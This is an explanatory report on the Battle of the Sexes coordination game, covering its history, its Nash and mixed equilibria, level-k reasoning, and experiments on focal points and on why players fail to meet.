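# Miscoordination in the Battle of the Sexes and how bad equilibria sustain themselves

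## The game and what makes an equilibrium bad

The Battle of the Sexes is a game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players want to spend an evening together but disagree about where. They choose at the same time and cannot talk first. If they pick the same place, both are glad, though the one who prefers that place is happier. If they pick different places, the evening is a loss for both.

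Textbooks mostly use the game to show that one situation can have several stable outcomes. It is harder to explain how the two players can fail to meet, sometimes evening after evening, when neither is acting foolishly.

### The story and the payoff table

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the game in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man and a woman can each go to a prize fight or a ballet. Following what Luce and Raiffa called "the usual cultural stereotype", he much prefers the fight and she the ballet, but both care more about going out together than about seeing what they like. Guarnieri and Luzzati (2018), in *Some reflections on the "battle of the sexes"*, knew of no earlier appearance of the game. Luce and Raiffa's book was widely cited, and one of the two wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a series on such works, that this was because it had been the subject's basic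 primer for at least two decades.

Later writers have had to explain why the couple cannot simply talk. In *Battle of the Sexes*, an entry in an online dictionary of games, the husband and wife have agreed on an event but neither can remember which one.

Luce and Raiffa gave each player 2 for meeting at their own favourite event, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite, and −1 for being apart. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann used the same table without a story and with 0 in place of −1, as Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025) point out in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the "Battle of the Sexes" game*. The zeros are now standard. In a 1994 textbook, Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein replaced the fight and the ballet with a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, calls the game BoS, which can stand for either "Battle of the Sexes"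 or "Bach or Stravinsky", and remarks that the conflict surely arises no more often between the sexes than within them. The old name has since fallen out of common use "for obvious reasons", as Farrell (2024) puts it in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*.

Call the players Ann, who prefers Bach, and Bob, who prefers Stravinsky. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

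| | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

For most of what follows, the payoffs only rank the outcomes. As Osborne stresses, a payoff of 2 rather than 1 means that Ann prefers Bach with Bob to Stravinsky with Bob, not that she likes it twice as much. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter when players weigh the probabilities of different outcomes.

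We can also describe each player's choice as insisting, which means going to their own favourite event, or conceding, which means going to the other player's favourite. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, rewrite the game with essentially these two actions, which makes it look the same to both players. Ann and Bob now meet exactly when they choose different actions, with one insisting and the other conceding. They miss each other if both insist or both concede.

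### The basic terms

A *best reply* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action of the other player. If Bob goes to Bach, Ann's best reply is Bach, which gives her 2 instead of 0. If he goes to Stravinsky, her best reply is Stravinsky, which gives her 1 instead of 0. The same holds for Bob, so each player's best reply is to go where the other goes.

Given what one player does, the *worst reply* is the action by the other that gives the first player the lowest payoff. If Ann goes to Bach, the worst reply is for Bob to go to Stravinsky, which gives them both 0. Bob would get 1 by joining her. With these payoffs, neither player can choose the worst reply to the other without lowering their own payoff.

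A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Write u for Ann's payoff and v for Bob's. The pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every action a′ open to Ann, and

v(a, b) ≥ v(a, b′) for every action b′ open to Bob.

Bob's action, b, appears on both sides of Ann's condition because she compares her action with the alternative while holding his fixed. When both choose Bach, she gets 2 by staying and 0 by switching.

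An outcome is *Pareto-inferior*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Being apart is Pareto-inferior because both players get 0, while meeting at Bach gives 2 to one player and 1 to the player who concedes.

A player's *security level* is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the other does. *Minmax and Maxmin*, a set of UBC lecture slides, calls it the "maxmin value" or "safety level". If Ann simply picks a concert, she may find herself alone there, so her security level without randomising is 0. If she instead goes to Bach with probability p, her expected payoff is 2p if Bob is at Bach and 1 − p if he is at Stravinsky. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 2/3. Ann can therefore guarantee an average of 2/3 by rolling a die and going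 to Bach on a one or two and to Stravinsky otherwise, provided that Bob cannot see the die before he chooses. Bob can also guarantee 2/3, by going to Bach with probability 2/3. Both players would still do better by meeting at the concert they like less, which is worth 1 to them.

### Checking the four cells

To find the Nash equilibria without randomising, one goes through the cells and checks whether either player would gain by switching alone.

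| Outcome | Payoffs now | Ann's payoff if only she switches | Bob's payoff if only he switches | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at Bach | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both insist (Ann at Bach, Bob at Stravinsky) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Both concede (Ann at Stravinsky, Bob at Bach) | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Both at Stravinsky | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both outcomes in which Ann and Bob meet are equilibria. Osborne interprets them as steady states, or stable social norms. If everyone in Ann's position and everyone in Bob's always goes to Bach, no single person has a reason to do otherwise. Osborne and Rubinstein describe the equilibria as conventions about who yields. If the players differ in age, for example, one convention could be that the younger yields to the older.

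Neither meeting is Pareto-inferior. Moving from Bach to Stravinsky gives Bob 1 more and Ann 1 less, and moving back does the reverse. A player who concedes every week may well have a grievance about fairness, but no outcome in the table would make both players happier.

Neither of the two outcomes in which the players end up apart is an equilibrium, because either player could do better by switching alone. If both insist on their own favorite, the one who gives way gets 1 instead of 0. If both concede, the one who switches back to their own favorite gets 2 instead of 0.

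This makes long spells of being apart puzzling. Being apart is the worst outcome in the table for both players, and either can gain by leaving it without the other's agreement, so it ought to be very unstable.

Whether miscoordination can last depends on what each player expects to happen if they change their action. Nash equilibrium assumes that the other player's action stays the same. Osborne suggests picturing each player as someone who meets a new opponent every time, knows from experience what such opponents do, and does not expect today's choice to affect anyone's behaviour tomorrow. Such players can still miss each other through a bad guess, or because both randomise, but two people who each know where the other is going will not stay apart. Suppose instead that Ann expects Bob to be at Stravinsky if she goes to Bach, and at Bach if she goes to Stravinsky. She then gains nothing by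 switching, and if Bob likewise expects Ann to be wherever he is not, neither has a reason to move. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) develops an equilibrium concept in which a player's expectations about the other may vary with the player's own act, and finds that this game, with these payoffs, then has some "very bad" equilibria. Alternatively, Ann may expect to gain 1 by switching tonight but also expect Bob to punish her for it on later evenings, and the resulting string of zeros can easily outweigh the gain.

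### Missing each other and settling badly

Two players can do worse than they could either by ending up apart or by reliably meeting at a place they both like less. The second cannot happen in the Battle of the Sexes, because each meeting place is one player's favourite. It can happen in Osborne's variant, where the only change is that both players prefer Bach.

| | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky |
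|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Bach | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both at Stravinsky is still a Nash equilibrium, because Ann's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if she went to Bach alone, and so would Bob's if he did. Both would be better off if they went to Bach together, but the Nash condition covers only changes that one player makes alone. This report calls such an outcome a *bad equilibrium*, meaning that it is stable under a stated equilibrium concept but Pareto-inferior.

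Osborne doubts that two people playing this game in a laboratory would get stuck at Stravinsky. His possible examples come from markets. Some people argue that Apple's computers were originally better than IBM's, or that the Beta video format was better than VHS, and that most users adopted the inferior standard because they needed to match each other. Whether those stories are true is a question for historians of technology, but they suggest that an equilibrium of this sort needs some reason why everyone was at Stravinsky to begin with.

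*Miscoordination*, by contrast, means that the players end up at different events. In *The Value of a Coordination Game*, Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022) define the term for symmetric two-by-two games as the players choosing different actions with positive probability. They use "coordination failure" for cases where the players settle on one pure equilibrium although both would prefer the other. Everyday usage doesn't separate the two, but the distinction matters because a remedy for one can cause the other.

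The table above is enough to see how. Suppose Ann and Bob always meet at Stravinsky, for 1 each, and a well-meaning friend persuades each of them separately to try Bach with probability p. Treating the payoffs as amounts that one can average, each now expects

2p² + (1 − p)².

That is less than 1 for every p between 0 and 2/3. At p = 1/2 it is 3/4, so the friend has moved both players in the right direction but made both worse off. To make them better off, the friend must persuade each player with probability above 2/3.

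Kets and colleagues use their own model of how players reason their way to a choice to prove that an investment subsidy can lower welfare in an economy stuck at no investment. This happens when the subsidy draws in some investors but not all, the payoffs from miscoordination are low, and the subsidy is not very high. Miscoordination can also be better for the players than a bad equilibrium. In their model of firms that might collude without an explicit agreement, the firms are generally better off colluding with some miscoordination than not colluding at all.

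If the players don't randomise, the Battle of the Sexes has no bad Nash equilibrium. The only bad outcomes are the two where Ann and Bob are apart, and neither is an equilibrium. Anyone who says they are trapped in a bad equilibrium of staying apart should therefore specify whether they mean another kind of stability or a different game.

### When going alone is worth something

Oddly, the payoff table gives Ann 0 when she is alone, whether or not she likes the concert. Guarnieri and Luzzati objected to this in 2018, and again with Rosa in 2025. Luce and Raiffa wrote that the man "much prefers the fight", but gave him −1 for being alone at either the fight or the ballet. These payoffs instead fit a couple for whom being separated completely spoils any event.

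Some game theorists who commented on a draft by Luzzati and colleagues were unpersuaded. One called the story "an optional extra" and said the point is to analyse the game as traditionally given. Teachers have removed the mismatch between the story and the payoffs by changing one or the other. In Brown University's course handout *Battle of the Sexes*, the story fits the zeros because Alice and Bob get no happiness unless they attend the same event. Course notes from McGill University instead change the payoffs, giving each player −1 when both are alone at their own favourite events and −3 when both are alone at the other's.

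How much does the repair matter? Luzzati and colleagues split each payoff into two parts, one for company and one for the event. Say that company is worth 5, the favourite event 4 and the other event nothing. In terms of Ann and Bob:

| | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Bach | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 5, 9 |

The two meetings are still the only Nash equilibria without randomising. But insisting on one's favourite now guarantees at least 4, whereas before no single action guaranteed anything, so ending up there alone is more disappointing than disastrous. When the players end up apart, each gets 4 if both insisted and nothing if both gave way.

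If the value of company falls to 3, meeting at Bach pays Ann 7 and Bob 3, while Bob would get 4 alone at Stravinsky. Each player then does best by insisting, whatever the other does, so going separately is the only equilibrium. The payoffs alone explain why this couple spends its evenings apart, without any trap. Neither meeting would be better for both, because whoever conceded would get 3 instead of 4. A coin toss between the two meetings would average 5 each, which beats 4, but the loser of the toss would do better to go alone to their own favourite. If only one of them cares more for the favourite event than for company, the only equilibrium is a meeting at that person's favourite.

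The critics are right that the story and the table do not match. But the puzzle depends on whether company outweighs the favourite event. Osborne says that he keeps the players indifferent between the two evenings alone only by convention, and that the analysis holds without this indifference. That is correct as long as Ann would rather hear Stravinsky with Bob than Bach alone, and Bob would rather hear Bach with Ann than Stravinsky alone. The friends in Philharmonie Luxembourg's *Bach or Stravinsky* (2006), an essay in a festival programme, have these preferences, so going to different concerts is still not an equilibrium for them, even though each may hear music they like.

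## Reasonable guesses that clash

Ann and Bob each have to guess where the other will go, and a sensible guess can still be wrong. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked how much we can infer about players' choices if we know only that they are rational and know each other to be rational. Both proposed a test called *rationalizability*, and every outcome in the Battle of the Sexes passes it.

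### Chains of belief

Bernheim assumes that each player assigns probabilities to the other's possible choices and picks whatever has the highest expected payoff. He also assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it of the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on. An action is rationalizable if a player can defend it under these assumptions.

1. The action is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do.
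2. That belief gives weight only to actions that the other player could defend as best replies to some belief about the first player.
3. The beliefs in step 2 must meet the same standard, as must the beliefs behind those, without end.

The chain of beliefs can be endless because it can run in a circle. Ann would go to Bach because she expects Bob there. He would go because he expects her there, and he expects her because he thinks she expects him. Going to Bach is therefore rationalizable for both players, and the same reasoning works for Stravinsky. Since each player can justify going to either concert, all four cells of the payoff table can result from rationalizable choices.

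The course notes *Economics 142* (Crawford, 2008) give a quicker check for two-player games. The check removes any action that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, then repeats the process on what remains. The rationalizable actions are those left at the end. Neither concert can be removed here, because each is the better choice if the other player is there.

The chains behind the two ways of missing each other look like this:

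| | Both insist | Both concede |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to | Bach | Stravinsky |
| because she expects Bob at | Bach | Stravinsky |
| because she thinks he expects her at | Bach | Stravinsky |
| Bob goes to | Stravinsky | Bach |
| because he expects Ann at | Stravinsky | Bach |
| because he thinks she expects him at | Stravinsky | Bach |

The players miscoordinate when both insist because each expects the other to concede, or when both concede because each expects the other to insist. Crawford's notes mention Alphonse and Gaston, two characters in an early twentieth-century comic strip who were so polite that neither would go through a doorway first.

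The players don't need to be certain of their guesses. If Ann thinks Bob will go to Bach with probability q, going to Bach is worth 2q to her and going to Stravinsky is worth 1 − q, so she does best to insist on Bach whenever q is above 1/3. Both players can quite easily justify insisting, because each need only see a slightly better than one-in-three chance that the other will concede. Conceding makes sense for both only if each is more than two-thirds sure that the other will insist.

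In these outcomes, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, some of the beliefs are false. When both insist, Ann is wrong about where Bob is going and about where he expects her to go. If she alone learned the truth in time, she would switch to Stravinsky.

Ann could not find the mistake by examining her own reasoning more carefully. In another game in Crawford's notes, a player's chain of reasoning includes an opponent who has misread that player's plans, which might make the player suspicious. Ann's chain has no such flaw, since she thinks Bob has read her correctly, and if he shared her beliefs they would meet. Crawford states a general theorem that if rational players have the same beliefs about how the game will be played, those beliefs must be in Nash equilibrium. But two rational people can have different beliefs. Bernheim treats whether players will expect an equilibrium at all as a question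 of psychology.

Learning afterwards what the other person did may not help either. Suppose that on Monday Ann and Bob both insist, and each expects the other to insist again on Tuesday. Both then concede on Tuesday and miss each other again. If each now expects the other to concede again, both insist on Wednesday, and so on. Real people would presumably notice the pattern before long, but to break it one of them has to repeat their last choice while the other switches, and the payoffs don't determine which of them should switch.

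### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Rationalizability rules out nothing in this game, so it can't predict how often players will fail to coordinate. *Level-k* models are more specific because they assume that people reason only a few steps ahead instead of following an endless chain. Crawford (2008) explains in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* that a level-0 player acts on instinct without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

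Most people appear to be at level 1 or 2, with perhaps some at level 3. Level 0 exists mainly as level-1 players' idea of everyone else. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which 88 people played 16 guessing games without learning how they had done. Each game allowed hundreds of possible guesses, so repeatedly matching one level's guesses exactly was very unlikely to be luck. Based on such matches, 20 people were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify, but statistical estimates put them in roughly the same proportions.

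For the Battle of the Sexes, start with a level-0 player who picks a concert by tossing a coin.

- **Level 1.** Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be at either concert. Bach is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and Stravinsky ½ × 1 = ½, so she insists. Bob insists for the same reason.
- **Level 2.** Ann thinks Bob is at level 1 and will insist, so she concedes.
- **Level 3.** Ann thinks Bob is at level 2 and will concede, so she insists.

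The pattern repeats, with odd levels insisting and even levels conceding.

| | Bob at level 1 | Bob at level 2 | Bob at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann at level 1** | Miss (both insist) | Meet at Bach | Miss (both insist) |
| **Ann at level 2** | Meet at Stravinsky | Miss (both concede) | Meet at Stravinsky |
| **Ann at level 3** | Miss (both insist) | Meet at Bach | Miss (both insist) |

A level-0 player meets anyone half the time.

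Reasoning at a higher level doesn't by itself help players coordinate. Two level-3 players miss each other just as two level-1 players do, because a pair meets only if one player is at an odd level and the other at an even one. If a share s of the people in each role insist, a randomly matched pair meets with probability 2s(1 − s). This is 42% if 70% are at level 1 and 30% at level 2. The probability is at most one half, which the players could achieve by each tossing a coin.

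These results depend on what level 0 does, which Crawford calls the main issue in specifying such a model. Suppose that Ann, at level 1, thinks Bob's instinct is to insist with probability p. Going to Bach is then worth 2(1 − p) to her and going to Stravinsky is worth p, so she still insists if p is below 2/3. Above 2/3 she concedes, and every higher level switches too. An experiment with a ten-cent difference in payoffs suggests that a small change in the payoffs can have the same effect.

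### Agreeing on who thinks further ahead

Level-k players assume that the other player reasons one step less than they do, without considering how sophisticated that player is. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, let players hold beliefs about each other's sophistication and find that these beliefs can lead them to coordinate without communicating.

In this model, each further step of reasoning takes more effort than the last, and a player continues only while the most they could gain by changing their mind is worth the effort. If Ann is inclined towards Bach, she could gain at most 1, by discovering that Bob will be at Stravinsky and switching. If she is inclined towards Stravinsky, she could gain 2, by discovering that Bob will be at Bach. She therefore has more reason to keep thinking when she is about to settle for Stravinsky. If players prefer their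 favourite strongly enough, and further thought can always change their minds, they eventually stop at their own favourite.

What Ann does next depends on how far she thinks Bob reasons. If she thinks he reasons at least as far as she does, she cannot anticipate the rest of his reasoning, so she follows her own conclusion and insists. If she thinks he reasons less far, she expects him to have already stopped at his own favourite, so she concedes. When both agree that Ann thinks further ahead, they meet at Stravinsky, which Bob prefers, so being thought the deeper thinker is a disadvantage in this game. When both think they are equals, both insist and they fail to meet. They coordinate as long as they agree about which of them thinks further ahead, even if they are wrong.

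Alaoui and colleagues tested this on 183 people at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Participants first took a test of strategic reasoning. The experimenters then told 106 of them that they were in the High group and 43 that they were in the Low group. The rest, who had middling scores, got no label and played separately. The High and Low groups played the Battle of the Sexes against opponents from each group, without learning the results. Players earned 50 for meeting at their less-liked option and nothing for failing to meet. Meeting at their favourite earned them 51 in one version of the game and 70 in the other.

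In the 70 version, 68% of High players insisted against another High player, but only 37% against a Low player. In the 51 version, the shares were a little over half and 35%. Low players hardly distinguished between opponents. In the 70 version, 60% of them insisted against either kind, and the difference in the 51 version was not statistically significant. This is the pattern to expect if High players were adjusting to what they thought Low players would do, while Low players were following their own reasoning.

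The labels had a large effect on who gave way but only a modest one on how often players met. In the 51 version, mixed pairs had a 41% chance of meeting at the Low player's favourite place, while same-label pairs had a 19% to 32% chance of meeting at any particular place. Alaoui and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but it counts only one of the two places where a pair can meet. The total chance of meeting was about 54% for mixed pairs and 50% for same-label pairs. In the 70 version, it was about 53% for mixed pairs, 44% for two High players and 50% for two Low players.

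Alaoui and colleagues checked whether the Low player simply had a first-mover advantage by using a variant in which players lose money if they both insist. Someone about to insist now gains most from realizing that they should avoid this loss. Their model therefore implies that players tend to stop thinking at conceding, and that High players should yield less to Low ones. The results fitted neither a first-mover advantage nor the idea that people had merely used the labels as a signal.

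The model implies that players still coordinate however much each prefers their own favourite, an awkward feature that Alaoui and colleagues discuss. If Ann always sees even a small chance that Bob will give way, a large enough prize should make her insist on her favourite, whatever she thinks of his reasoning.

### Obvious meeting places

A couple who know nothing about each other's reasoning might still meet if one concert is the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a *focal point* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Both players see that it stands out, and each expects the other to act on it. A focal point therefore gives both players the same chain of beliefs.

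In one of Schelling's examples, two people have to meet in New York City without having arranged where. In Bernheim's retelling, two locals will generally both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. But if a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habits, no place is obvious to both.

Schelling thought that focal points would also work for people who disagreed about where to meet. In one of his stories, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store. Even if they prefer different departments, both should go to the obvious meeting place, because otherwise they won't meet at all. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) quotes his reason: "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". On this view, if posters for the Bach concert covered the town, Bob should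 go to Bach, and Ann should expect him to.

### A difference of ten cents

For decades, most evidence for focal points came from games in which both players were equally happy with every meeting place. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested games in which they were not, and found that even a tiny difference was enough to make people fail to meet.

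The experiments began with an unpaid pilot in Chicago. People imagined being matched with a student and choosing between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building across the street, according to the instructions in *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*. When meeting at either building was worth $100 to each player, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two randomly chosen players would meet 82% of the time. When one player would get $101 for meeting at the Sears Tower and the other would get $101 for meeting at the AT&T Building, about 60% of people in each role chose the tower, and the chance of meeting fell to 52%.

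In the main experiment, students played for real money in random, anonymous pairs, and each chose X or Y. X stands out a little more, perhaps because it comes first. If their choices differed, neither got anything. In the unequal versions, player 1 got more for matching on Y and player 2 got more for matching on X. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen player 1 and player 2 would match.

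| Payoff at less-liked option / at favourite | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 / $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 / $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 / $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 / $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Players in the $5.10 version would have done better if they had ignored the ten-cent difference, as one would expect with five dollars at stake. More surprisingly, they failed to coordinate mostly because they conceded. More than 70% in each role chose the option that the other player preferred. When the difference was a dollar or more, most people chose the option they preferred themselves.

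In his talk, Crawford explains the reversal with a level-k model. The model assumes that when the payoffs differ, a level-0 player slightly favours their own preferred option, choosing it with probability p. A level-1 player's expected payoff is then 5p from conceding and, in the ten-cent version, 5.10(1 − p) from insisting, so conceding is better if p is above 5.10/10.10, or about 0.505. In the one-dollar version, insisting yields 6(1 − p), so conceding is better only if p is above 6/11, or about 0.545. If p is between 0.505 and 0.545, level-1 players concede over ten cents but insist over a dollar, and level-2 players do the opposite. With 70% of players at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the model comes within about ten percentage points of every figure in the unequal games.

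That is a good fit, but it needs p to fall in a narrow range, and the experimenters chose the behaviour of level 0 knowing these results. Crawford concedes in the same talk that a similar model of another game may be overfitted because researchers are free to specify level 0. The unpaid pilot also didn't show the reversal. The fall in coordination is better established than the explanation for it.

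### How far the result extends

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether larger prizes make people more likely to coordinate on a focal point. Each of 288 students played a single game with the options A and B. With equal payoffs, the chance of matching was 75% for a prize of 50 pence, 72% for £5 and 96% for £15. When one player earned 20% more from matching on A and the other earned 20% more from matching on B, the chance of matching was about 50% at every level of stakes, and the choices were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. The experiment could not show whether people concede over trivial differences, because each player's favourite always paid 20% more.

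In the unequal games, the players ranked the meeting places differently, and at each place one player got more than the other. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the two differences. An Italian couple must meet at one of two pizzerias, one of which stands out because it is Italian. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, but neither cares which pizzeria they go to. Inequality of this kind didn't stop people from using the focal point. The main obstacle was conflict over where to meet, which Ann and Bob have.

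Even people whose interests align can fail to use a good focal point. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students $5 for matching another student's choice from a list of three. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city. When it was Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and students matched no more often than if they had picked at random. Students could see that Shanghai was the odd one out, since 92% of another group chose it when asked to pick the item that was different.

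Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that the students reasoned differently about the two lists. With the obscure names, many seem to have used *team reasoning*, looking for a rule that would serve both players well if both followed it, such as "choose the odd one out". With the famous names, they seem to have tried to predict which one would appeal to the other person. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs may have a similar effect, by leading players to think as individuals rather than a team.

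If the payoffs distract people from the label, a more conspicuous label should help. Rojo Arjona and colleagues tested this with pictures of a pie that had one red slice and one or more white ones. Two players won money if they chose the same slice, and in some games they disagreed about which slice was best. With only two slices, the results were much like those of 2008. With eleven slices, the red one was far more conspicuous, and people chose it about 20% more often, even in games where they disagreed. The disagreement still led some of them to choose a white slice.

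Those participants saw only one kind of pie. When a separate group saw all the kinds, they chose the red slice more often in almost every game, and the number of slices no longer made a difference. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think these people learned to look for the red slice from the most obvious pies and then did the same with the others.

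## Independent randomising and its cost

If neither concert stands out and neither player can guess how the other thinks, Ann and Bob might each leave the decision to chance. A *mixed strategy* is a choice that a player makes at random with fixed probabilities, independently of the other player. With mixed strategies, the Battle of the Sexes has a third Nash equilibrium besides the two in which the players meet. In the third, they miss each other more often than they meet, and both would be better off at either meeting, so it is a bad equilibrium.

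### Finding the odds

Ann has a reason to randomise only if she expects the same payoff from both concerts. If she expected more from Bach, her best reply would be to go there every time. If q is again the probability that Bob goes to Bach, her expected payoffs are equal when 2q = 1 − q, or q = 1/3. Bob must therefore insist with probability 2/3. By the same calculation for Bob's payoffs, Ann must also insist with probability 2/3.

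Because the two choices are independent, the probability of each outcome is the product of the players' separate probabilities.

| Outcome | Probability | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both concede | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both at Bach | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | 2 | 1 |
| Both at Stravinsky | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 1 | 2 |

The players end up apart with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3. A player who gave way to the other every week would get 1.

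Ann and Bob would do slightly better if they each tossed a fair coin. They would then meet half the time and expect 3/4 each. But if Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann can expect 1 by always going to Bach, and Bob has the same incentive to insist on his own favourite. Insisting remains the better choice for each until the other insists two-thirds of the time. When both insist that often, each expects less than the 3/4 they would get from fair coins.

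Now let each meeting pay a to the player whose favourite it is and b to the other, with a > b > 0. Ann is indifferent when aq = b(1 − q), which gives q = b/(a + b). In equilibrium:

- each player insists with probability a/(a + b);
- each expects ab/(a + b);
- they are apart with probability (a² + b²)/(a + b)².

In *Battle of the Sexes*, the Brown University handout, the payoffs are 7 and 3, so each player insists with probability 7/10 and expects 2.1. With b fixed at 1, the formulas give these results:

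| Payoff at favourite (a) | Chance that each insists | Chance of being apart | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 52% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 67% | 56% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 80% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | 82% | 0.90 |

The expected payoff is below b in every row. In the mixed equilibrium, Ann expects the same payoff from conceding as from insisting. Conceding gives her b when Bob insists and nothing when he doesn't, so her expected payoff is less than b. The same is true for Bob. However strongly the players prefer their favourites, each does worse in the mixed equilibrium than by always conceding to someone who always insists.

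### Why Ann's odds depend on Bob's payoffs

Each player's odds depend only on the other's payoffs, so if Ann comes to love Bach more, Bob becomes less likely to join her there. Suppose that meeting at Bach now pays her 5 instead of 2, and nothing changes for Bob. She is now indifferent when 5q = 1 − q, or q = 1/6. In the new equilibrium, Bob goes to Bach half as often as before, while Ann goes as often as she did.

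This is because if Bob kept to his old odds, Ann would no longer be indifferent and would go to Bach every time. She can stay indifferent when the prize is better only if her chance of getting it is lower. Bob has no motive to change his odds to keep Ann indifferent, since he is indifferent himself. The equations give the odds at which neither player would want to change, but they don't show how the players would arrive at them.

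Kets and colleagues count this against the mixed equilibrium. In their alternative for coordination games, each player starts with an impulse and revises it by imagining the other's impulse, and players choose an action more often when its payoff rises. That is closer to how one would expect people to behave, and experimenters who studied other games, where the only equilibrium is mixed, found that people do respond to their own payoffs. But Kets and colleagues prove their result for games in which both players face the same decision, and they add that it is less clear that such introspection would lead players to consistent expectations in the Battle of the Sexes.

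### Players with nothing to tell them apart

The usual argument for expecting two people to play an equilibrium that is worse for both than either of the others is based on symmetry. Game theorists associate it with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who wrote *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966), Harsanyi had already objected that the existing theory gave no unique solution for two-player games in which the players' interests partly agree, and outlined a theory that would give a determinate solution for every class of game.

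Any advice to Ann and Bob has to be the same for both, because their positions are identical when described in terms of insisting and conceding. If both are told to insist, or both to concede, they miss each other, and each would have done better to ignore the advice. If both are told to insist with probability s, and the other player does so, insisting pays 2(1 − s) and conceding pays s, which are equal only at s = 2/3. Insisting with probability 2/3 is therefore the only advice that both players can follow independently, knowing that the other is following it too, without wanting to do something else.

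I think the weak point is the premise that nothing tells the players, or the concerts, apart.

The advice to go to Bach is also the same for both players, and it brings them together. One can exclude it only by treating the concerts' names as meaningless, so that swapping Ann with Bob and Bach with Stravinsky leaves the game unchanged. Real pairs also tend to differ in some way that could guide who yields, such as age or, in the experiment by Alaoui and colleagues, test scores.

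Independent randomising is more plausible for anonymous strangers. In the $10 version of Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment, the payoffs had the same ratio as Ann and Bob's. The mixed equilibrium predicts that 67% of players insist and 44% of pairs match, which is close to the actual results. In the ten-cent version, it predicts that about half of the players insist, but fewer than 30% did. A level-k model can account for both results, so the close fit in the $10 version is weak evidence that anyone was playing the mixed equilibrium.

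Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raises a broader doubt about equilibrium reasoning. Each player has a reason to play their part only if they believe the other will do the same. He says many people will find this circular argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". The argument is especially weak here because, even if Ann is certain that Bob insists with probability 2/3, all her choices have an expected payoff of 2/3, so she has no reason to prefer the equilibrium odds.

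### What happens when players adjust

Suppose Ann and Bob play every week and gradually shift towards whichever choice has worked better. Ann currently insists 70% of the time and Bob 65%.

- For Ann, insisting is worth 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 and conceding 0.65, so she starts to insist more.
- For Bob, insisting is worth 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 and conceding 0.70, so he starts to insist less.

Each change gives the other player more reason to continue. The gap widens until Ann always insists and Bob always concedes, and they meet at Bach every week. If Bob had insisted slightly more than Ann at the start, they would have ended up at Stravinsky. Players who adjust this way will therefore leave the mixed equilibrium as soon as a small difference appears between them, and both will be better off.

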